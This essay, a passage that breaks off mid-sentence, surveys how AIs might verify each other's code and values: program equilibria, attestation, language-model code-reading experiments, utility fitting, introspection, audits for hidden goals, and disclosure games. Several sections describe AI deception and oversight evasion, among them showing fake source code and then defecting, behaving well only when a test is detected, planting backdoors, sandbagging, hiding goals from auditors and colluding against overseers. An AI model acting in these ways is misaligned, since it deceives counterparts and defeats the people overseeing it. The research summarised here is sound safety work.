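A program could also predict its opponent by running it. But if A's program starts by running B's, and B's starts by running A's, neither will ever finish. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that avoids this, called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, for example 1%, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the action that program chooses.

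Suppose both funds submit this program. A's program has a 1% chance of cooperating at once and a 99% chance of simulating B's. The simulated program has the same odds of cooperating at once or simulating A's, and so on. The chance that the simulations continue beyond *n* layers is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so they are certain to end. They take 100 layers on average and go beyond 500 less than 1% of the time. The last layer always cooperates and each layer above copies the one below, so both programs cooperate.

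B cannot gain by submitting a different program. If B's program always defects, A's program cooperates only 1% of the time and B expects 30,200 instead of 40,000. Defecting occasionally also leaves B worse off. For each percentage point B's program cuts from its cooperation rate, B gains 100 units from cleaner streets but loses 198 because A's program copies it. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

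Simulation works less well with more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) considers a program that simulates each of two opponents with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 1%, each simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, so the simulations multiply without end.

AIs that prefer different methods can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that if one player submits εGroundedFairBot and the other submits a proof-based program similar to DUPOC, the two programs cooperate and neither player can gain by switching programs.

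### Checking conduct without checking values

All of these programs check only what the opponent will do in one particular game, not what its goals are. DUPOC contains no utility function, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that programs of this kind do not refer to payoffs. Two AIs with different goals, such as making paperclips and making thumbtacks, could therefore submit the same program.

This is action verification, and it would not help the two AIs in the earlier example choose among their three projects. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that program equilibria can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself. X, Y and Z are all better than no deal for both AIs, so suitable programs could enforce any of them, but the choice among them still depends on both AIs' true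 values.

Reading code does not make their reports honest, either. If A exaggerates its preference for X as before, B can prove from the code which numbers A's program will report, but not that they differ from A's real values. B's program can check whether another program outputs "give to climate", but not whether it reports honestly, because honesty depends on facts about A that the submitted program does not contain.

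To learn A's values from its source code, B would have to read the whole agent's code and find a utility function that governs its choices. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their code contains no such function to look up.

### Is this the code that is really in charge?

The theory assumes that each player is bound by the program it shows. This is true in Tennenholtz's version of the game because the computer that passes the programs around also runs them. Two AIs that met without such a computer would need some other assurance that each runs the program it shows.

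*Proof of Collusion*, a forum post about AIs that cooperate against human interests, includes a simple example from Nisan Stiennon. An AI writes DUPOC, shows it to its counterpart and claims it is its own source code. The counterpart cooperates and the AI defects. Everything the counterpart proved about DUPOC was true, but DUPOC was not making the decision. The authenticity problem is that an AI can easily prove it has a cooperative program, but it is much harder to prove that this program makes its decisions.

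A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues covers players who get only partial information about each other's programs. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. If both players have them, the stable outcomes of the program game are exactly those of the original game (leaving aside strategies that involve randomising). An AI that can display one program while running any other has undetectable deviations. If both funds could do this, reading code would achieve nothing and both would go back to cleaning their own streets.

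Even genuine code may not be enough, because an AI can exist in more than one place. B might let A read everything on the machine B is negotiating from while another copy of B runs elsewhere, or waits offline for a certain date. A would have verified only one copy, and the others could break the agreement. B could also keep the agreement itself but later build a successor that breaks it, so A would need to know what B's code allows B to build as well as what B will do.

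Simulation is also less reliable with a real AI, which might have a clock, sensors and a network connection, and might notice if a simulation got any of these wrong. In the program game, a simulated program cannot behave differently from the real one because both receive exactly the same input. But if B could detect a simulation, it could cooperate there and defect in reality. A would copy the cooperation it had seen and get 20,000, while B would get 50,000.

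Ordinary testing has the same problem. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can misbehave undetected on any input outside the test set, so tests deter cheating only if the agent cannot distinguish them from real situations. They connect this with evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

### The limits of proof

A proof about the real program on its real input avoids this weakness, because the proof holds even if the program can detect a test. But even if B hands over its real code, A has no guaranteed way to find out what that code will do. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

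For example, suppose a program runs a long calculation and cooperates once the calculation finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such programs cooperate could also tell whether any calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Lin and colleagues list Rice's theorem among the practical obstacles to program equilibrium.

The theorem rules out only a checker that works for all possible programs and always gives an answer. Many particular programs are easy to analyse, and DUPOC doesn't always need an answer because it gives up after *k* characters and defects. If B's program has to act within a fixed number of steps, A can in principle find out what it does by running it for that long.

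If B wants to be trusted, it could also make A's task easier by writing its code in a form that is simple to verify, and a counterpart like DUPOC would give it a good reason to do so. *Proof of Collusion* suggests that AIs might rewrite themselves for this purpose, but warns that an AI doing so might also add a backdoor, a hidden trigger for different behaviour, that nobody could find with any realistic amount of computing power. Even a careful inspection would not rule out a backdoor that makes the program defect unless it produced a valid proof that the program cooperates on every input.

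Such a proof may be infeasible for a large neural network. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives this as a reason to prefer simulation. The AI could still write a small, provable program to handle one deal, but it would then face the authenticity problem again, because it would have to show that the small program was really in control.

Programs that were not written to be readable can be too hard to analyze in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. A 2014 follow-up gave every program a built-in way to simulate its opponent safely.

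### Hardware attestation

Stiennon thought an AI could probably solve the authenticity problem with secure enclaves, secure boot, audits of chip factories and proofs about chip designs. He listed these in a single sentence and didn't work out a protocol.

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and is designed to stop even the machine's owner from altering that program. In remote attestation, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the program inside the enclave and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. If B runs its negotiating program in an enclave, A can check that the signed fingerprint matches the code B showed A. Secure boot protects the rest of the machine by checking the signature on each piece of software before it starts.

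Both depend on the chip working as claimed, which the other two measures on Stiennon's list are meant to establish. For the chip's design, he suggested probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written in a format that lets a verifier be confident in a very long proof after reading only a few randomly chosen bits.

| Measure | What it can show A | What A still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | B's machine started with approved software | Whoever approved the software, and that nobody has taken over the machine since |
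| Remote attestation | The enclave is running the code that B showed | The chip's manufacturer, and that nobody has extracted the secret key |
| Proof about the chip's design | The design meets its specification | That the specification is adequate and the factory followed the design |
| Audit of the chip factory | The factory followed the design | The auditors, and everyone who handled the chip afterwards |

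These measures move trust from B to other parties, which may still be an improvement. Two AIs might both trust a manufacturer with no stake in their deal more than they trust each other. They could also let a neutral party run both programs on its own server, which would recreate the computer in Tennenholtz's game. But a very capable AI might corrupt a manufacturer, an auditor or a neutral server, and its counterpart would have to allow for that.

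Attestation can show that a certain program is running in a certain enclave, but it cannot show that B has no other copies or that the program controls anything important. A would be safer if B first transferred the money or equipment involved in the deal to the attested program, because B's other copies would then have less to cheat with. If both AIs transferred their resources to the same program, they would be close to building a joint successor.

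In practice, A would probably be fairly confident in B's code but not certain. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC for this situation. It receives a list of programs its opponent might be running, with a probability for each, and cooperates if the ones that provably cooperate with it have a high enough total probability. With a threshold of 90%, it would cooperate with an opponent that was 95% likely to be running the code it had shown. But this version loses DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation, because the opponent may be running one of the other programs.

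### Experiments with language models

Language models can analyse code less rigorously, by reading it much as a human programmer would. Several recent experiments have tested how well this works. In all of them, the researchers' software ran the strategies the players submitted, so no player could show one strategy and follow another.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the right answers. They also tested the models on versions with uninformative class names and on versions with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string.

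The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% when all the names were meaningless, so it was not just relying on descriptive names. Some weaker models did much better when they reasoned step by step. For example, Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code rose from 40.2% to 79.7%. The models made more mistakes on programs that involved randomness.

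These scores are impressive, but an error rate of about one in eight would matter in a high-stakes deal. The test was also easier in some ways than a real negotiation. The opponent in the question always cooperated, so the models did not have to predict how two programs would act while reading each other. The programs came from a public library of strategies, and nobody had designed them to fool a language model. A dishonest AI could test many programs on a model similar to the one its counterpart uses, then submit one that the model misread. Newer models would probably score higher, but they could also write more deceptive code.

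Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, each agent wrote a program that played ten rounds of a game, and from the second stage on, each could see the code its opponent had used in the previous stage. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten matches of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and ten of the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can collect each other's coins.

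Programs designed mainly to mislead were common only among the agents with permission to deceive, according to another language model that classified the programs. Yet these agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

The researchers also simulated an evolving population in which more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, pure payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were each stable. Across the two games, being able to read code did not reliably favour honest agents.

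The programs analysed their opponents' code mostly in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other, but by rewriting their programs between stages. Only 9.9% of the later programs showed no connection to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents drifted towards simple strategies similar to tit for tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition, which would not help two AIs that expected to make only one deal.

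In Glass's game, each player's strategy is a short document in plain English rather than code. One player, the dictator, has a sum of money and either splits it equally with the other player or keeps it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies played all nine, including itself, in both roles.

A strategy that shares only with players who would share with it scored highest. One that never shares scored lowest, because only the strategy that shares with everybody shared with it. The strategy that shares with everybody came second to last, because three of the conditional strategies also took everything from it.

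Glass points out that a language model, unlike exact matching, can recognise the same strategy in different words, but that it will sometimes misread a strategy. With the payoffs he used, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, so it had much more to lose from being misread than from misreading another player. When the winning strategy meets a copy of itself, its rule "share if they would share with me" is consistent with both players sharing and with neither sharing. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for two DUPOCs, but here the language model had to choose, and it chose to share.

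Duclaux and colleagues ran Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which programs could see more or less of each other. Greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread through a population. They regard this partly as a warning, because some safety methods rely on AIs to check or argue against one another, and AIs that can read each other well enough to cooperate might collude against the people overseeing them.

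## Can anyone check what a neural network values?

A neural network's code does not state a goal. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network produces the outputs its developers want. Another AI could read every weight and still not know what the network would prefer in a negotiation. To fill in B's column for X, Y and Z, A would have to infer the values from B's choices, ask B for them, or study what happens inside B. Researchers have tried all three methods on large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

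### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs drawn from a set of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

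They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. A model sometimes answers the same question differently, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a random number from a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*. The probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is then

*Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*,

where *Φ* gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

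The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems, and that these become more coherent as models get larger.

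A model's fitted values can differ from its own account of them. The utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly.

A bargainer needs to know how far apart outcomes are in utility, as well as how an agent ranks them. This method estimates that distance from how consistently a model chooses between two outcomes, whereas bargaining theory measures it by an agent's attitude to gambles. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Under expected utility theory, the utility of a lottery equals the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, and larger models came closer to this. The fitted utilities might therefore be a rough guide for bargaining with a large model.

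Larger models also had more similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. An AI might therefore make a fair first guess at its counterpart's values by looking at its own. But this guess would miss the differences between their values, and the terms of a deal depend on those differences.

### Do the choices fit together?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reply that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little. To test whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases, they took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which gave 100 "ladders" of seven tiers. A ladder might run from a government that bans a religion to one that fully protects it. The model then chose between each tier and the same 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better tier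 over those statements at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the ladder-and-statement pairings passed this test. The models understood the ladders well enough to pick the better tier 97.3% of the time when they compared two tiers directly, but they became inconsistent when they compared the tiers with something else. In a negotiation, such a model might accept a deal and then turn down the same deal with a bonus added.

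Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. With reasoning switched off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Letting these models reason before answering raised their scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but the score of GLM-4.5, an open model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. Most lines still rose overall, and a tier's position helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. The test is also lenient because a flat line passes, so a model that rejected all seven tiers would look perfectly coherent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average line was notably flat, which may explain part of the score.

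The models that reasoned were much more consistent about some subjects than others. They passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training texts. Two AIs might then establish reliable numbers for one part of a deal but not another.

Inconsistency is a serious problem for a merge because the fitted utility function depends on which comparisons the inspector chooses. Two inspectors could both test B fairly but ask different questions and arrive at different functions. The joint successor would act on one of them, while B's later choices might fit the other.

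*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with sums of money. If a person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, a $20 payment should make them indifferent to swapping the first for the second. When the researchers asked language models for such figures, no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging a person's preferences, not their own, but an AI negotiating on someone's behalf would depend on such judgments.

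Even a consistent ranking may not affect what a model does outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then gave the models competition tasks, which were to write essays, grant abstracts and reports, and to translate texts. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won, sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low.

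The models' own rankings of the outcomes made no detectable difference to their work. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake favoured the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. A direct plea for effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. Their work also got worse when the sponsor would fund a plainly harmful cause, so they did react to what the sponsor would fund.

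This experiment measured effort, but a negotiator mostly makes choices, so a fitted ranking might predict how a model bargains better than it predicts the model's effort on essays. A would need to check this before relying on the ranking, especially if the deal required B to work hard at something A could not observe.

### Can a model report its own values?

An honest AI could describe its values, but its description might be wrong. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) compared the two in language models that made medical diagnoses.

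For each patient, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers also asked for the probability that the patient was ill. They used these answers to estimate how bad the model considered a missed illness compared with a false alarm. Leaving deferral aside, a model that considers a missed illness nine times as bad should diagnose illness whenever the probability is above 10%. If it does so only above 30%, it is acting as though a missed illness were 2.3 times as bad.

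They then asked each model to state these costs itself and checked how many of its decisions the stated costs would have produced.

| Model | Decisions that match the costs the model stated | Decisions that match the costs fitted to its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

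The fitted costs had an advantage because they came from the models' decisions. Even so, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave an account of its priorities that was wrong for three-quarters of its decisions. The models often exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness. Asking about a specific patient improved the self-reports only slightly for two models and not at all for the others.

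The costs implied by a model's decisions also changed when the researchers added a probability to the prompt, even if it was the model's own earlier estimate. The models then deferred less. So what A learns about B's values might depend on whether A's questions state the probabilities.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The models usually moved in the right direction, but often stopped short or went too far. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 25% of cases with minimal reasoning and in 12.5% with high reasoning. Two AIs therefore could not build a reliable joint successor just by instructing a language model to maximise the function they had agreed on.

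The gap between stated and revealed preferences depends partly on how researchers measure it. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), models' abstract statements match their choices in specific situations much better if the models may answer the abstract questions neutrally. If they may also stay neutral in the specific situations, many do so almost every time, and the match falls to around zero or below. An AI that preferred not to reveal its values could also give neutral answers, and an inspector would struggle to tell them from real indifference.

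### When self-reports become accurate

Testing a self-report requires knowing the right answer. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore gave a model preferences that the researchers had designed. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character cared about five features of some product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine, and the researchers set the importance of each feature at random. During training, the model saw only examples of choices, never a description of the preferences behind them.

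Early in training, the preferences implied by the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. But when the researchers asked it how much each feature mattered, its answers had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences it was acting on. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences although nobody had trained it to do so. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well, but their reports stayed poor under the same training.

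If B were at the earlier stage, it could answer every question about its values sincerely and still give A the wrong numbers. A could not easily detect the error from B's behavior, because the model's choices were similar at both stages.

Atkinson and colleagues found a difference inside the network between models that reported accurately and models that reported badly. The network processes information in 64 successive layers, and they measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. Layer 38 contributed most to reporting in both groups. It also contributed most to choosing in the accurate models, but in the inaccurate ones layer 49 did. On a scale where 1 means that the two tasks use the weights in the same pattern, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08, across 32 matched pairs.

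An inspector could use this check without understanding the report, but would need access to the weights. The experiment also didn't include models that knew their preferences and misreported them on purpose. Such a model might pass the check, since it could consult its true preferences and then distort them.

Measuring inside the network matters because a model's report may be accurate for the wrong reason. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer, a type of neural network, because it was trained to, not because it has examined itself. A report is "grounded" if a change in the internal state would also change the report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested this by altering a model's internal activity without changing its input text, and found that this affected its reports.

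The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the wider evidence is mixed. A model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations seemed to use information that an outside observer would lack. But models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. When researchers planted hints about the answer in a question, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. A counterpart that could read B's reasoning would therefore still miss some of the causes of B's choices.

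### Looking for a goal the model does not admit

If B deliberately hides a goal, A needs something closer to an audit. Researchers practise such audits by training a model to have a secret goal, then asking people or AI agents who don't know the goal to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model secretly pursued high scores from the system that graded it, at the expense of what its developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that looked for this goal found it.

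Auditors did less well in a later exercise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the team could not identify these models with black-box access, which lets an auditor see a model's outputs but not its internal workings.

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a larger, repeatable test, so they built 56 models from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a tendency to praise only researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers used two training methods to instil these behaviours and two more to teach the models not to admit to them. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess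 was right. The agent ran 16 audits of every model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could do, besides ordinary chat | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Read the results of a separate automated test | 30.9% |
| Alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Dictate the start of the model's answers, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Make the model write the user's messages, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
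| Make the model continue plain text, with a helper AI | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools did not require access to the model's internal workings. The helper AI wrote many varied prompts, and the model's responses often resembled its training material, which the auditors never saw. The text-continuation tool was especially effective when the researchers had trained the model on documents describing its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of such models that also had the weaker training against confession.

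Tools that inspect a model's internal workings helped the agent only with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them.

The tools often found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. In one case, a model tended to write fake solutions that passed only the tests it could see. One tool detected internal activity related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might get more out of the same access.

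Internal access looked more useful in other experiments. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), tools that examined a model's internal activity helped auditors extract secret information in every setting but one. However, dictating the start of the model's answers, without examining that activity, also worked very well in two of the settings.

Access to internal workings is therefore less decisive than one might expect, but this does little to help a negotiating AI, which would probably have less access than any of these auditors. Even the agent limited to chat could write the model's standing instructions and start as many conversations as it liked. A negotiating AI might get only one conversation, with a model whose instructions the other side had written.

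Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has a hidden goal, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects hidden goals 35.5% of the time and finds nothing in B, A should still think there is a 39% chance that B has one. With the best tool's detection rate of 58%, that chance falls to 30%. For the most difficult group of models in AuditBench, audits succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average. At that rate, A should still think there is a 44% chance of a hidden goal after an audit finds nothing.

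Audits do better when the model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent examine five models. These auditors identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and did not flag the two harmless ones. By contrast, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors using a fixed set of black-box methods never detected a planted loyalty until the researchers told them whom it served.

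In 2025, rival developers Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's leading public models from the outside for harmful tendencies, and each published its findings. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic has since developed a measure of how easily one can tell audit conversations from real use.

### Why a planted goal is easier to find

These success rates probably overstate how well an auditor would do against a real counterpart. In an experiment, the auditors know that there may be something to find, and the researchers can tell them afterwards whether they found it. A real inspector who finds nothing can't tell whether the AI is honest or the search was inadequate. Apparent faults can also mislead an inspector. In AuditBench, the tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false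 leads.

Knowing the answer also makes methods look better than they are. After the sandbagging exercise ended, the researchers tried several promising techniques on the same models, but by then they knew which models were underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that these results are not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked in a blind audit.

A planted goal may also leave clearer traces. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief further training on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. A goal that emerged gradually over all of training could be spread more widely. Researchers also choose planted behaviours that they can describe in a sentence, and a network's own values may not have such a short description.

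Planted goals can in one respect be harder to find than goals that arose by accident, because researchers may train a model intensively to conceal them, while an accidental goal might be noticeable in ordinary conversation. In AuditBench, the chat-only agent found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. But an AI that could gain from a negotiation would have a reason to hide its values, wherever they came from.

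Even a successful audit would not give A what it needs for a merge. The audits test only whether someone can name a hidden behaviour, such as B secretly favouring Z, and do not measure its strength. The weight in the successor depends on whether B values Y at 0.8 or 0.2.

### Could a network hand over the part that holds its values?

Wei Dai has suggested a way for neural networks to merge without writing down their utility functions. In a forum exchange, another participant objected that an advanced AI might act like a utility maximiser while its utility function was inside a neural network and hard to formalise. Dai replied that the AIs would only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encoded their values, then optimise for a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He added that they would probably have to look inside the parts to set the weights.

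Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence that it might be possible to check what a neural network values. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes estimated each outcome's utility from the activity that a description of the outcome produced in the model. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to the models' answers.

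With probes of this kind, a joint successor could describe a possible outcome in words, feed the description to both original networks and read a utility from each. It could then put the two utilities on a common scale and add them with the agreed weights. But it would have to keep most of both networks, because a probe can't read a utility until its network has processed the description. The successor would also search for the outcomes with the highest scores, and these might include cases where a probe was badly wrong.

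A probe is not an independent check on B's honesty either, because the researchers trained the probes to match utilities they had already fitted to the models' answers. If B gave A dishonest answers, a probe trained on them could learn to reproduce the false utilities.

Dai also considered that the values might be too intertwined with the rest of the network for anyone to separate them, and that this might get worse as an AI became more intelligent. He doubted this would be true of every AI, and thought AIs with separable values might outcompete the others because they could merge.

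The experiment with fictional characters shows how separation could go wrong. Atkinson and colleagues had stored the new preferences in a small set of added weights, so they knew where to look. Even so, the layers that mattered most for the model's choices changed during training, and in the models with inaccurate self-reports, they differed from the layers that mattered most for the reports. If B isolated the part of its network that shapes how it describes its values, it could hand over something other than the values it acts on. A would face the authenticity problem again, and B might not know whether it had shared the right values.

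## Can an AI reveal its values without being exploited?

Suppose neural networks could be inspected well enough for an AI to prove what it values. With verifiable disclosure, B could show A its true column for X, Y and Z or keep quiet, but it could not pass off false numbers as true. B might still have good reasons to keep its values private, because if A learned what B most wants to avoid, A could threaten B with it.

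### How silence gives an agent away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that agents who can prove what they know often end up revealing all of it. Suppose A and B are dividing resources, and A concedes more the stronger it believes B to be. B's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and B can prove it without using any resources.

If B stayed silent whatever its strength, A would estimate it at 0.5, the average. If B were stronger than that, it would do better to prove its strength. But then A would know that a silent B was below 0.5, and would lower its estimate to 0.25. Now any B above 0.25 would disclose, and the estimate for a silent B would fall to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the weakest B has nothing to gain from disclosing. A therefore learns B's strength even when B says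 nothing.

The same argument applies to values. In the three-project example, A gained by reporting 1, 0.4 and 0 when its true values were 1, 0.8 and 0.1. If A could prove its values, an A whose values really were 1, 0.4 and 0 would do so and get X. B could therefore treat a refusal to prove them as a sign of bluffing.

Unravelling helps the party trying to learn a secret, but it can hurt the party that holds it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker facing a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI adviser knows the defender's type, can prove it publicly, and wants to help the defender. The table gives the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

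| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the adviser, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from doing nothing, so it chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the adviser, a strong defender gets a public proof of its strength, and the attacker leaves it alone. When no proof appears, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender now gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5.

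The adviser never lies, and at each point it does the best it can for the defender. Silence in both cases would have kept the payoff at 2, but an adviser that knows the defender is strong will want to say so. It would have to commit to silence before learning whether the defender is strong. The AI that defended a castle and could not lie had the same problem.

Private advice can also backfire. In another of their examples, the adviser speaks only to the defender, but the attacker knows that the defender will be well informed and changes its plan, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to prove that such cases exist, so the examples do not show how common these cases are. But the examples give an AI a reason to hesitate before it develops a way to prove its values, because once it has one, others will draw conclusions from its silence.

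### When silence remains ambiguous

Unravelling depends on A knowing that B could have disclosed. If there is a 10% chance that B cannot prove its strength, A cannot tell whether a silent B is hiding something or has no proof to offer. A's best estimate of a silent B's strength then settles at 0.24, and any B weaker than that does better by staying silent. If the chance is 50%, that estimate rises to 0.41. An AI built on a neural network would have a believable excuse for silence today, since nobody can yet prove what such a network values.

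Disclosure may also take more resources than it is worth. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, mention both exceptions and add that unravelling can fail even when disclosure takes no resources and everyone knows it is possible.

An earlier version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022) includes an example about a village at the foot of a mountain. On a square map, the village runs along the left and bottom edges, and the ground rises with distance from the nearer edge. The village's warriors are camped somewhere on the slope. An enemy wants to drop paratroopers as close to the camp as possible, while the village wants them to land high up, far from its houses.

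If the village says nothing, the enemy aims at the average position of all the camps that would stay silent. A camp near the left edge and a camp near the bottom edge are both low, but the point halfway between them is higher than either. A village with a low camp gains from silence, so unravelling stops while every camp below a height of about 0.38 is still hidden. An AI's values also have many dimensions, so if it said nothing about them, its counterpart might assume an average that suits the AI better than the truth would.

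### A war that neither side wants

DiGiovanni and Clifton use an example about war, adapted from the political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar, in which secrecy harms both sides. A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A offers B a share, and if B refuses, they fight and the winner takes the whole territory. B wins with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Only B knows its strength.

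A strong B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war and will refuse any smaller share. A weak B expects 0.2. A therefore has two sensible offers.

| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | B accepts, A gets 0.8 | B fights, A expects 0.2 |
| 0.6 | B accepts, A gets 0.4 | B accepts, A gets 0.4 |

If *q* is the probability that B is strong, the low offer is worth

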